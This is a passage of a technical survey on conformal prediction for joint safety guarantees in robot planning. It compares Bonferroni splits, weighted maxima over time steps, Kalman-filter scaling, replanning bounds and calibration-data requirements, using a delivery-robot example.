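| OES10 | 16 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| Product prices | 16 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The house-price data shows an extreme case of what goes wrong when errors are left unscaled. The average side is about 940 times longer than it needs to be, even though coverage is exactly on target at 90%.

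Dividing the calibration data matters mainly when there is little of it. On OES10, which has only 50 to 60 calibration examples, Sampson and Chan's boxes have sides 37% longer. On the product prices, with about 1,470 examples, the difference is 1%. For river flow, standard deviations gave sides 35% longer than quantiles did. This is consistent with extreme errors distorting standard deviations, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

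On the water-quality data, the unscaled maximum produced smaller boxes than quantile scales did. If errors are already comparable, estimating separate scales adds noise and may bring no benefit. A team could check this on pilot runs before choosing a method.

Rousseau and Messoudi didn't include a Bonferroni split in their comparison, so it can't show how much any of these methods gains over the union bound. They also rank methods by volume, which is a poor measure for the robot. Volume is the product of the bounds, so a 1% reduction in any bound reduces it by 1%. The required clearance is the sum of the bounds, so a 1% reduction in the 0.5 m pedestrian bound shortens it by 5 mm, while a 1% reduction in the velocity bound shortens it by only 1 mm.

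If the robot's bounds grow as assumed earlier, the Bonferroni split that minimizes volume gives the camera and dynamics model about 1.1% each and the pedestrian predictor 2.8%. The robot then needs about 0.74 m of clearance, 2 cm more than with the earlier split, which was chosen to minimize clearance.

### Equal coverage for every component

The method of Wen and colleagues instead makes each component's bound hold as close to equally often as possible while keeping joint coverage at 1 − α. They call it minimax because it minimizes the largest single-component coverage. If one component's bound holds on 99.5% of runs and the others hold on 97%, the method narrows the first bound and widens the others until the coverages match.

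This resembles an equal Bonferroni split, except that the size of the equal shares depends on the joint data. If three components always fail together, each can have a miss rate of the full 5%. The method uses tuning data to balance the components and separate calibration data to set the threshold. Joint coverage is exact for finite samples, but the components become perfectly balanced only with unlimited tuning and calibration data.

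Wen and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem and on four problems in accelerated MRI, where software reconstructs a medical image from fewer measurements than usual. A hospital may want to bound several measures of image quality at once, with no obvious rate for trading one against another. Wen and colleagues criticize Sun and Yu's search because nothing in it encourages balance between the quantities. They think Sampson and Chan's scales bring the coverages closer together but can be improved.

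A safety engineer might want equal coverage for similar reasons. The robot's emergency brake might rely on the velocity bound alone, or separate suppliers might each have to answer for how often their component breaks its bound. Equal coverage also prevents one component from using up nearly the whole miss rate, as the pedestrian predictor did in an earlier example. The robot's makers may also be unable to say how many metres of position error are as bad as one degree of heading error.

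Equal coverage is usually wasteful if the bounds serve only one purpose and the designers know how each error affects it. An equal Bonferroni split would make the delivery robot keep an extra 8 cm of clearance so that its camera and dynamics model could fail as often as its pedestrian predictor, even though the collision argument doesn't require equal failure rates.

### Regions that are not boxes

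Separate bounds always form a box because they allow any combination of errors in which each error stays within its own bound. The box includes corners where all errors are large at once, even if this almost never happens. Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods on 13 datasets in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, and only two of the methods produced boxes. In a simulated example with two target quantities, the boxes correctly grew where the data were noisier, but they could not match the circular shape of the true distribution.

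For two independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the smallest 95% region is a circle of radius 2.45. The joint method's box has sides of 4.47 and an area only 6% larger. But if a robot's clearance must cover the sum of the two errors, it has to allow for the worst corner of the box, where they sum to 4.47. The largest sum in the circle is 3.46, so the box requires 29% more clearance.

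A safety argument can use any region for which the planner can find the worst case. For a union of boxes, such as the more exact version of Rousseau and Messoudi's method, it can check each box in turn and use the largest clearance that any of them requires. For an ellipse centred on zero, there is a formula. If the ellipse contains all errors e with eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q, where the matrix Σ sets its shape, the largest value of a weighted sum cᵀe is

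$$\sqrt{q\,c^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,c}\,.$$

More flexible regions can be smaller but harder to use. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (Meyer and Xu, 2026) fits a region that can follow curved or separate clusters of errors. It uses one part of the calibration data to determine the region's shape and another to set its size, so the coverage is exact, and it reports considerably smaller volumes than with ellipses. But no simple formula gives the worst error inside such a region. The planner would have to search for it numerically, and if the search missed the worst point, the robot could leave too little clearance even though all its bounds held.

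## Time steps, other agents and replanning

So far, each component has had one bound for the whole run, set by its largest error at any step. This suits the robot's camera, but predictions of a pedestrian's position get less accurate further into the future. A bound wide enough for the twentieth step is much too wide for the first, so planners usually use a separate bound for each step. Each bound adds a failure event that can invalidate the safety claim.

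For the delivery robot, three components over 20 steps require 60 bounds. Replanning adds more because the robot updates its predictions at every step. It first predicts the pedestrian's position at all 20 steps, then one step later at the remaining 19, and so on, for a total of 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 predictions. With 20 camera errors and 20 velocity errors, the claim could involve 250 bounds. With four pedestrians it could involve 880, and an equal Bonferroni split would need at least 17,599 runs.

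Some of these bounds may be unnecessary, depending on the deterministic argument.

### A share of the miss rate for every step

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) split the total miss rate α equally across the T time steps of a run. They calibrate a bound on the prediction error at each step separately, with a miss rate of α/T. By the union bound, all T bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − α.

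Their planner is a model predictive controller. At each step it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again with new predictions. Every plan keeps the robot's next position far enough from the predicted pedestrian to allow for the one-step-ahead error bound, so the robot is safe at the next step if that bound holds. Safety over a 20-step run therefore depends only on the 20 one-step-ahead bounds, instead of 210. The bounds for later steps affect the quality of the plan, but the safety proof doesn't rely on them.

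The proof assumes that the planner finds a permissible plan at every step and that the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians behave.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps and α = 0.05, using 2,000 calibration runs. In 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%), the bounds held for all the predictions made at the start of the run. Replanning gave more direct routes than following the first plan to the end, and it lowered the average value of the objective, which penalizes high speed, from 414 to 367.

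In their second test, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at a crossing. The car planned 60 times in 30 seconds, but they divided the miss rate by 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration runs, so the shares summed to 10% over the whole drive instead of 5%. They also used the smallest bound from any planning time for each prediction distance, and let the planner relax the distance constraint when it could not otherwise find a plan. The car came too close to a pedestrian in only one of 100 drives, but the 95% guarantee does not cover the planner they tested.

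### A weighted maximum over the run

The alternative is to take one maximum over all the steps. If e_t is the prediction error at step t, Cleaveland and colleagues score a run by

$$S=\max(w_1e_1,\;w_2e_2,\;\dots,\;w_Te_T),$$

where each w_t is a positive weight. (Their paper writes the weights as α_t, but they have nothing to do with the miss rate.) Multiplying an error by a weight is the same as dividing it by a scale, so a threshold q on the score gives each step the bound q/w_t.

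Cleaveland and colleagues choose all the weights together by optimization, on runs that they set aside for this purpose:

1. Divide the calibration runs into two sets.
2. On the first set, find the weights that make the (1 − α) quantile of the scores as small as possible. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, since otherwise the best choice would be to make them all zero.
3. Fix the weights and calibrate the threshold on the second set in the usual way.

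As with scales from pilot runs, the guarantee is exact, and all T bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α.

Step 2 is difficult for an ordinary solver partly because each run's score is the maximum of its weighted errors. An exact formulation needs a yes-or-no variable for every run and step to mark which weighted error is the largest, or 1,000 variables for 50 runs of 20 steps. Cleaveland and colleagues drop these variables and require only that a run's score be at least as large as each of its weighted errors. A solver could then make some scores larger than necessary, but this can never lower the quantile. They prove that the smallest achievable quantile therefore does not change.

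The quantile causes the other difficulty, because it is itself the solution to a minimization problem. For scores S₁, …, S_n, it is the q that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\alpha)\max(S_i-q,\,0)+\alpha\max(q-S_i,\,0)\Big].$$

Putting this inside the search for weights would give one minimization within another. Cleaveland and colleagues replace the inner one with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. These are linear, except for the complementarity conditions, which require at least one variable in certain non-negative pairs to be zero. The whole problem is then a linear complementarity program. On pedestrian data, solving this program took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for the exact formulation, and the weights were almost identical.

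Minimizing the quantile does not minimize the average width of the bounds. Write r_t = q/w_t for the bound at step t. Because the weights sum to 1,

$$\frac{1}{q}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{r_t},$$

so making q small means making the sum of the reciprocals large, and the smallest bounds contribute most to that sum. Suppose two steps have bounds of 0.1 m and 1 m. Halving the first raises the sum from 11 to 21, but halving the second raises it only to 12. The optimization therefore gains more from removing 5 cm at an early step than from removing 50 cm at a late one. A planner that is short of space at the late steps might do better with weights that minimize the sum of the bounds. Either choice keeps the coverage guarantee.

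The sum of reciprocals also mixes units if it includes several components. The delivery robot's makers could use one weight for each component at each step, 60 in all, but they would first have to convert the errors to a common unit, such as metres of clearance.

### What the pedestrian and F16 tests found

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the two approaches at a miss rate of 0.05. Their first test used a neural network that predicts the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. In each of 100 trials, they randomly split 1,291 recorded runs into 646 for calibration and 645 for testing the bounds. They used 50 of the calibration runs to choose the weights and the other 596 to set the threshold.

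The weighted maximum covered 95.58% of test runs, compared with 99.45% for the union bound, and gave much smaller regions. In one trial, its weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the last, so the last bound was about 18 times as wide as the first.

The second test predicted the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet manoeuvring to avoid the ground. The predictions spanned 25 steps, again 2.5 seconds, with 1,000 calibration runs and 900 test runs. Coverage was 95.3% with the weighted maximum and 99.3% with the union bound.

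They also varied how many of the 1,000 F16 runs they used to choose the weights. Average coverage was the same with 100, 200 and 400 runs, but its standard deviation across trials rose from 0.77 to 0.87 to 0.95 percentage points because fewer runs remained to set the threshold. Using more runs to choose the weights made the bounds slightly narrower.

### Rounding and overlapping failures

The union bound's coverage of over 99% could come from rounding to whole places in the sorted lists, from runs on which the bounds at several steps fail together, or both.

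We can't separate these causes without knowing how many runs the union bound used. Cleaveland and colleagues do not state this for their experiments, but they define the method on the full calibration set. Their F16 results support the view that they used the full set, because they report a single coverage figure for the union bound across all three divisions of the runs. If they had used only the second set of runs, that coverage would have depended on how many runs went into choosing the weights. The table therefore assumes 646 runs for the pedestrians and 1,000 for the F16.

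| | Pedestrians | F16 altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 20 | 25 |
| Share of each step | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Bound at each step | Largest error | Second-largest error |
| Miss rate of each step after rounding | 1/647 = 0.155% | 2/1,001 = 0.200% |
| Sum over all steps | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 0.55% | 0.70% |

For the pedestrians, rounding reduces the sum from 5% to 3.1%, and overlapping failures reduce it further to 0.55%. For the F16, rounding has almost no effect, so nearly all of the drop from 5% to 0.70% comes from overlapping failures.

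The joint miss rate is about 3.6 times the miss rate of one step for the pedestrians, over 20 steps, and about 3.5 times for the F16, over 25 steps. Dividing the sum of the per-step miss rates by the joint miss rate gives the average number of steps that failed in a run with at least one failure, which was 5.6 for the pedestrians and 7.1 for the F16. Prediction errors can be expected to persist across steps in this way, since a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly at step 8 is still away from the predicted position at step 9.

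These figures are based on few failures. A joint miss rate of 0.55% amounts to between three and four runs in each pedestrian trial, and all 100 trials drew on the same 1,291 runs, so a few unusual walks probably caused most of the failures. If the union bound had used only the 596 runs in the second set, the pedestrian figure would be 3.3 steps instead of 3.6, and the conclusion would be the same.

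Lindemann and colleagues' test with 2,000 runs also supports it. With that many runs, each bound is the fifth-largest error and the 20 miss rates sum to 5.0%, so rounding again has almost no effect. They found two failed runs out of 500, compared with about 25 expected if the failures had never coincided.

The union bound is therefore likely to be much more conservative over time steps than over the three components. A sensible mixed scheme for the delivery robot would take a maximum over the steps within each component and use a Bonferroni split only between the three components, as the earlier examples did with E₁, E₂ and E₃. The weights let the makers do this without giving every step the same bound.

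Coverage alone doesn't show how much space the union bound wastes. Its coverage was similar in the two tests, but the weighted maximum shrank the regions more for the pedestrians than for the F16. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to longer tails in the pedestrian errors (very large errors were more common). Their plots of the error quantiles support this explanation, since moving from the 5% miss rate to the per-step share enlarged the pedestrian bounds much more than the F16 bounds. Rounding enlarges the pedestrian bounds further, because it sets each one at the largest error in 646 runs.

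### Scales that a filter computes while the robot runs

Weights chosen before deployment are the same on every run, but a robot that tracks its position with a Kalman filter can use scales that change with conditions. The filter repeatedly predicts the robot's next state and corrects the prediction using a new measurement. At each step it produces an estimate and a covariance matrix, which describes how large the estimate's error is likely to be in each direction. The covariance grows when measurements are poor.

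Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, use this matrix to scale the errors. Their simplest method computes

$$d_t^2=(s_t-\hat s_t)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_t^{-1}\,(s_t-\hat s_t),$$

where s_t is the true state, ŝ_t the estimate and Σ_t the covariance. If the state is a single number, d_t is simply the error divided by the filter's own standard deviation. The calibrated region at each step is an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) whose shape comes from the filter and whose size comes from the recorded runs. The filter already provides the scales, so this method needs no separate runs to choose weights.

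These scores provably give a valid guarantee for a whole run, using either a union bound over the steps or the maximum score over the run. For 20 steps and α = 0.05, the union bound needs at least 399 calibration runs, while the maximum needs at least 19.

Suppose the state is a position in two dimensions and the filter's Gaussian model is exactly right. With 20 steps and α = 0.05, the union bound needs a radius of 3.46 standard deviations at every step. Calibrating the maximum error across the steps would need a radius of 3.45 if the errors were independent, and 2.45 if they always exceeded a given radius together. Using the maximum therefore reduces the radius by between almost nothing and 29%. A real filter would usually fall somewhere between, because each estimate carries over part of the previous estimate's error.

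Weisman and colleagues also propose two methods for errors that are not Gaussian. In one, a neural network turns the filter's output into a convex region that need not be symmetric. In the other, a network represents the likely states as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so the region can consist of separate pieces, for example when the robot could be in either of two similar aisles. Both methods need training runs as well as calibration runs, but the guarantees are the same.

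They also say that a different Kalman-type filter may run after deployment if it uses the same model of the system. Their theorems don't support this, because the theorems assume the same filter in every run. If the deployed filter's errors are larger, relative to its covariance, than those of the filter used in calibration, the threshold may be too small.

### Errors that carry forward through a dynamics model

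*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* describes a union bound over the time steps as potentially too conservative and instead uses Cleaveland and colleagues' optimized weights for a learned dynamics model. This model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The method uses error intervals for the network in a reachability analysis, the same kind of worst-case check that Waite and colleagues apply to perception errors. It also trains the controller to earn a high reward while extending the period for which the safety proof holds. The paper tests the method on seven tasks, which cover balancing a pole on a cart, lane following, drone control and navigation.

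The preference for narrow early bounds may be an advantage when a reachability calculation carries uncertainty from each step into the next. A wide interval at step 1 then enlarges the reachable set at every later step, while one at step 20, the last step, enlarges only that step's set.

The network predicts one step at a time, so it can make predictions over any horizon. But a threshold calibrated on the maximum error over 20 steps doesn't cover step 21, so a longer claim needs a new calibration with runs at least as long as the claim covers. The final safety probability also includes a separate statistical bound for the machine's starting state, whose distribution is unknown. The maximum over prediction errors doesn't cover a failure of that bound, so that failure counts as an additional event.

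### Bounds that must hold at every replanning time

The one-step-ahead bounds guarantee safety only while the planner can find a plan, and new predictions can rule out a plan that was acceptable a moment earlier. In a simulation from *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024), a robot had to reach a target among three pedestrians by step 20. Lindemann and colleagues' planner classified the target as safe at step 0 but unsafe at step 2, which left no permissible plan even though no pedestrian had actually blocked the target.

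Stamouli and colleagues solve this by keeping the old predictions. Suppose the robot has predicted the pedestrian's position at step 20 three times, and each prediction has an error bound that defines a circle around it. If all three bounds hold, the pedestrian will be where the circles overlap. A position far enough from at least one circle is therefore safe, even if it is too close to another. New predictions can only enlarge the space available to the planner, so a plan that is permissible at the start remains so until the end.

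This argument needs more bounds than the one-step proof, because the planner may rely on any prediction it has ever made. For 20 steps, all 210 must hold together. Stamouli and colleagues use the score

$$S=\max_{t<\tau}\frac{\lVert y_\tau-\hat y_{\tau\mid t}\rVert}{\sigma_{\tau\mid t}},$$

where y_τ is the pedestrians' true position at step τ and ŷ_{τ|t} is the prediction of it made at step t. The scale σ_{τ|t} is the largest such error in the 2,000 training runs. The network may fit its training runs unusually well, which would make the scales too small, but the threshold corrects for this because it comes from fresh runs.

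There were 610 calibration runs, and the target miss rate was 0.1. Dividing that rate equally among 210 bounds with a Bonferroni correction would have required at least 2,099 runs, so the union bound would have given infinite regions. Calibrating the maximum instead made a guarantee possible with the 610 runs available.

In 1,000 test runs, the paper's regions contained the pedestrians 973 times and those of Lindemann and colleagues 984 times. The paper concludes that its regions are tighter, but the evidence is weak. With 610 calibration runs, a maximum score should cover about 90% of new runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for a test of this size. Chance is very unlikely to produce 97.3%. The test runs may have been easier than the calibration runs, or the calculation may have differed from the published formula. The paper also doesn't say whether the count of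 984 refers to all 210 predictions or only to the 20 that the union bound was meant to cover. The drawings of one simulated run do show smaller regions for the paper's method.

### Several agents and changing crowds

The maximum can also be taken over agents. Lindemann and colleagues defined the error at each step of their simulations as the largest error for any pedestrian. Three pedestrians then need the same number of bounds as one, although each bound is wider. The maximum also doesn't depend on how the pedestrians are numbered, whereas a separate bound for each pedestrian would require consistent numbering across runs.

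*Who Moved My Distribution?* calibrates a separate threshold for each prediction distance. The score for predictions three steps ahead, for example, is the largest three-step error in the run. Each threshold holds for a whole run with the chosen probability, but thresholds for different distances may fail on different runs, so a planner that needs them all to hold together must still use a union bound over distances. The paper is inconsistent about agents. The main text describes a maximum over all of them, but a footnote says the calibration is applied to each agent separately, which would also require a union bound over agents.

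All these methods assume a fixed number of agents. Lindemann et al. and Stamouli et al. both leave arbitrary numbers of agents to future work, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* tests only scenes with two or three agents.

The rank argument does not need a fixed number of pedestrians. The delivery robot's makers could score each run by the largest error for any pedestrian present, and give a run with no pedestrians a score of zero. Each run would still have one score, and the scores would be exchangeable if the new run's crowd came from the same distribution as the recorded crowds. A Bonferroni split would need a maximum number of pedestrians, fixed in advance, so that the shares could not sum to more than α.

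The guarantee would average over crowd sizes, however, and a large error is more likely in a larger crowd. In a constructed example, 90% of crossings have one pedestrian, 10% have ten, and errors are independent across pedestrians. A threshold that fails on 5% of all crossings then fails on 2.8% of those with one pedestrian and about 25% of those with ten. If larger crowds become more common in the yard after calibration, the overall miss rate will rise above 5%.

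The makers could reduce this problem by using pilot runs to choose a larger scale for larger crowds. The robot can count the pedestrians before it can measure its prediction errors, so the scale can depend on the count without affecting the guarantee. The makers also need a rule for people who arrive partway through a run. The score has to include every prediction the planner relies on, and a pedestrian whose movement the robot should have predicted but did not would make the score infinite.

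Other agents may also respond to the robot by moving differently when its planner leaves more space. This is another way new bounds can change the errors they have to cover. *Who Moved My Distribution?* measured this effect by comparing a single calibration with repeated calibration on runs recorded under the latest bounds. A third version also retrained the predictor each time. The two-agent test allowed a miss rate of 15% and the three-agent test 10%. The table shows the percentage of individual predictions that missed and the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

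| Method | Two agents: missed | Two agents: succeeded | Three agents: missed | Three agents: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two agents, the single calibration gave bounds that were much too wide, and the robot sometimes deadlocked. With three agents, all of which used conformal bounds in their own planning, the bounds failed four times as often as allowed. The share of runs with at least one failed bound was probably even higher, because the table counts individual predictions.

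Repeated calibration brought the miss rates close to or below their targets, but the bounds may not converge. The convergence proof assumes that each change in the bounds affects the agents' behaviour so little that the next change is smaller. In the three-agent test without retraining, the bounds appeared to settle after four rounds but began to change again in later rounds.

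## The data that each method needs

A Bonferroni split can use separate recordings of each component, but joint calibration needs joint data, which takes more equipment to record.

### What a joint record contains

For the delivery robot, a joint record covers one crossing of the yard by the complete system, using the planner that the makers intend to deploy. It pairs each component's outputs during the crossing with a more accurate measurement of what happened.

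| Error | What the robot logs | What a reference instrument measures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, e₁ | Its estimated position at each step | Its true position |
| Dynamics, e₂ | Its commands and the velocity its model predicts | Its true velocity |
| Pedestrian, e₃ | Each predicted path and the time of the prediction | The pedestrian's true path |

The robot does not need the reference measurements once it is in service. Jahanshahi and Chen likewise calibrate their bound with the true state of the simulated vehicle, including the velocity, which the vehicle never measures while it drives. They therefore limit their method to settings where a team can record the full state offline. A simulator provides the full state without extra equipment, but in a real yard someone has to install instruments to measure it.

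The clocks also have to be synchronized. If a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, a clock offset of 0.1 s can add 0.14 m of false error to a prediction or hide as much real error. The reference instrument also has some error. If it is accurate to within 0.02 m, the makers can add 0.02 m to each position bound, and the bound stays valid by the triangle inequality.

A record with several pedestrians needs a rule for matching the robot's tracks to real people. Guo and colleagues compute forecast errors only for tracks that they can match consistently. In a joint score, an unmatched pedestrian would count as a missing prediction and make the score infinite.

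Joint records are much easier to collect for software that handles text. Kotte runs three language models in sequence on each of 1,000 calibration samples, so every sample gives three scores, and the later models receive the real outputs of the earlier ones.

### What teams usually have instead

A robotics team is more likely to have a separate dataset for each component than one that covers them all. For example, it may have labelled images from one site, logs of commands and motion from a test track, and a public collection of pedestrian paths from somewhere else. These are suitable for training but not for joint calibration. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* trains each stage on its own input-output pairs, but its calibration needs the first input, the true intermediate value and the final outcome from the same example.

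Even a careful robot study may collect data for each component in separate sessions. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated a four-legged robot's obstacle detector in simulated rooms. They used separate motion-capture recordings of the real robot to estimate how it responds to commands. No run in either set contains both the detector's error and the error in the robot's response to commands.

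Pedestrian data may also be scarce. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) argues that real trajectory datasets are often too small to split into training, calibration and test sets, and recommends training predictors whose uncertainty estimates are already accurate. Such a predictor may work well, but it has no conformal guarantee without separate calibration runs.

### Why separate recordings cannot show the joint miss rate

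Suppose the makers have 500 joint records and store each component's errors in its own file, with the runs in the same order. Each bound fails on eight runs, and all three fail on the same eight. If someone then shuffles the pedestrian file, any calculation on that file alone still gives the same bound and miss rate, because it contains the same errors. But the number of runs on which the camera and pedestrian bounds fail together drops from eight to an average of 0.13 (8 × 8/500).

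With separate recordings, as with the shuffled files, there is no way to match camera errors with pedestrian errors. More data makes the estimate of each component's miss rate more precise, but the joint miss rate can still lie anywhere between the Fréchet limits.

Recording the components in pairs narrows the range of possible joint miss rates but does not determine the exact rate. If three bounds each fail on 5% of runs and each pair fails together on 1%, the joint miss rate is 15% − 3% plus the rate at which all three fail together. That rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, so the joint miss rate is between 12% and 13%.

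### What "valid under any dependence" leaves out

The union bound holds under any dependence between component failures, but each component's own bound must still be true when that component runs inside the whole system. Testing each component alone is therefore not enough.

Suppose the makers of a pedestrian predictor calibrate it on hand-corrected tracks, which give each pedestrian's past positions exactly, and get a bound of 0.5 m with a miss rate of 1/60. In the yard, the robot locates the pedestrian by adding a measured distance to its own estimated position, so a camera error shifts the track that the predictor receives. The calibration doesn't guarantee the 0.5 m bound for these shifted tracks, and neither does the union bound.

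This mismatch has long been common. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) reports that most forecasting methods used only the most likely state from the perception system and treated it as certain.

*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* separates the two sources of error. Let R₂ be the predictor's error when it receives the true track, and R its error when it receives the perceived one. The paper defines the effect of the upstream error as ΔR₁ = |R₂ − R|, so that

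$$R\;\le\;R_2+\Delta R_1 .$$

Calibration on perfect tracks bounds only R₂. If that bound has miss rate d and a second bound on ΔR₁ has miss rate c, their sum bounds the full error with probability at least 1 − c − d. The union bound repairs the guarantee here only because someone has measured ΔR₁.

### Three ways to repair the predictor's bound

The most direct fix is to calibrate the predictor on the inputs it will receive. The makers run the perception system on recorded images, pass its tracks to the predictor, and compare the predictions with the true paths. The resulting bound covers R itself, and its miss rate can be used directly in the union bound. This method needs runs with both sensor data and true pedestrian paths, but it needs less than full joint data because the dynamics error doesn't have to be measured.

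The scores in *Predictive Semantic Safety* and *JEPA-Shield* apply the same idea to a whole prediction chain, without a separate bound for each stage.

Another repair needs no new recordings. The makers can prove how far the prediction can move when its input is wrong by no more than the camera bound. Take a simple predictor that measures a pedestrian's velocity from two positions one second apart and extends the line for h seconds. If each position may be wrong by up to q₁, the prediction can move by at most

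$$(1+h)\,q_1+h\,q_1=(1+2h)\,q_1 .$$

With q₁ = 0.2 m and a prediction two seconds ahead, that adds 1.0 m to the pedestrian bound, which grows from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. The required clearance grows from 0.8 m to 1.8 m. The miss rates don't change, because the proof fails only if the camera bound or the perfect-track bound fails, and the union bound already includes both failures.

This repair works with separate datasets, provided that each represents the yard. Its weakness is that it assumes the worst case, in which the two positions are wrong in opposite directions. If both are wrong by 0.2 m in the same direction, the velocity is still right and the prediction shifts by only 0.2 m. For a neural network, the proof also needs a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes, and such limits tend to be loose.

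The makers can also calibrate the predictor only on runs where the camera bound held. Let α₁ be the camera's miss rate, and let α₃|₁ be the miss rate of the pedestrian bound among those runs. Then

$$P(F_1\text{ or }F_3)=P(F_1)+P(\text{not }F_1)\,P(F_3\mid\text{not }F_1)\;\le\;\alpha_1+(1-\alpha_1)\,\alpha_{3|1}.$$

The right side equals 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₃|₁). The two coverage rates multiply even if the failures are dependent, because the second rate is conditional on the first bound holding. If α₁ and α₃|₁ are both 1/60, the total is 3.31%, compared with 3.33% from adding them.

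The larger benefit is a tighter pedestrian bound. Suppose glare puts the camera estimate 3 m off, and the predictor is then 5 m off. This run already counts toward the camera's share of the miss rate, so the pedestrian bound doesn't have to cover it too. A plain Bonferroni split would count the run against both components.

The makers have to fix the camera bound before they select the runs. With 500 runs, they could calibrate the camera on 250, which sets its bound at the fourth-largest error. That bound would fail on about four of the other 250, leaving about 246 to calibrate the predictor. If the runs are independent, the remaining ones are a random sample of runs on which the camera bound holds, so the rank argument applies to them. The robot doesn't need to check during a crossing whether the bound holds.

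### Guarantees for one fixed calibration set

The makers have only one calibration set. How far the true miss rate may be from the target depends on whether they calibrated one threshold or several.

Suppose the runs are independent, the scores are continuous, and the bound is the v-th largest of n scores. Let t be the value that a new score exceeds with probability a. The bound's true miss rate is greater than a exactly when the bound lies below t, and this happens when fewer than v of the recorded scores exceed t. The number that do has a binomial distribution, so

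$$P(\text{true miss rate}>a)=P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,a)\le v-1\big).$$

This is another way to write the beta distribution that Lindemann and colleagues give for the coverage. The table applies it to 500 runs and a total miss rate of 5%, split equally among the three separate bounds.

| | One joint threshold | Three separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration | 25th largest score | 8th largest error of each |
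| Distribution of the true miss rate | Beta(25, 476), mean 4.99% | Beta(8, 493) for each, mean 1.60% |
| Chance of exceeding the target | 47% | 41% for each bound |
| Calibration with 90% confidence | 19th largest score | 4th largest error of each |
| Mean miss rate after that | 3.8% | 0.8% each, at most 2.4% together |
| Fewest runs for 90% confidence | 45 | 203 |

The joint threshold needs one confidence statement at 90%, whereas each of the three separate bounds needs about 96.7%, as calculated earlier. Meeting these confidence levels moves each separate bound from the eighth-largest error to the fourth-largest, which halves its miss rate. If each halving adds 0.13 m, as assumed earlier, the required clearance rises from 0.80 m to 0.93 m. The joint threshold moves only from the 25th-largest error to the 19th-largest, which would add about 0.05 m if its bounds grow at the same rate.

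The 96.7% allows for bounds that come from the same runs. If three teams each record 500 runs independently, their calibration errors partly cancel. The sixth-largest error of each component is then enough, and gives about 94% confidence, calculated directly from the sum of three independent beta variables. The extra clearance falls to about 5 cm, about the same as for the joint threshold.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows the gap between the two kinds of guarantee on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded urban driving. The task was to predict vehicles' future positions using 1,000 calibration examples, with at least 90% coverage required in at least 90% of 1,000 trials. Split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average, but in too few of the trials. Methods designed for a fixed calibration set met both requirements.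 With 1,000 calibration examples, the binomial formula implies that about 49% of standard calibrations fall short of 90% coverage.

*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the stricter guarantee for a robot's obstacle detector because the actual coverage may differ from the nominal level when the calibration set is small.

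### One score for every room

Dixit and colleagues use the same guarantee and collect their data in a way that makes the perception bound reusable. Their robot has to reach a goal in an 8 m by 8 m room without hitting chairs. They built 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each, using computer models of real furniture.

In each of 400 rooms, the detector ran from the same 2,000 robot configurations that the planner would later choose from. A room's score is the smallest margin that, when added to the predicted boxes, makes them enclose all the visible chairs from every configuration. The 800,000 views therefore give only 400 data points, one per room. With a miss rate of 15%, the calibrated margin was 0.75 m.

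The guarantee is conditional on the fixed set of 400 rooms. With 99% probability over the draw of those rooms, the enlarged boxes enclose the visible chairs from all the sampled configurations in at least 85% of new rooms. By the binomial formula, the 99% requirement moves the threshold from the 60th largest score to the 44th, as if the target miss rate were 11% instead of 15%.

Their tests also show that the robot does worse when too little data is left for calibration. They split 400 rooms between fine-tuning the detector and calibrating it. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin was 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76% of trials. With 100 calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires the seventh-largest score, which is like aiming for a miss rate of 7%.

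The worst case over positions matters because planners differ in where they take the robot. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that averages the errors over rooms and positions, which gave a margin of only 0.05 m. They then changed how strongly the planner favoured paths towards the goal. The averaging method misclassified occupied space as free in 54% of trials before the change and 64% after it. With the worst-case margin, the figures were 0% and 2%.

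On the real robot, the worst-case method was safe in 27 of 30 rooms, while the averaging method hit a chair in half of them. The formal guarantee does not strictly cover these trials, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had up to five chairs, while the real rooms had four to eight.

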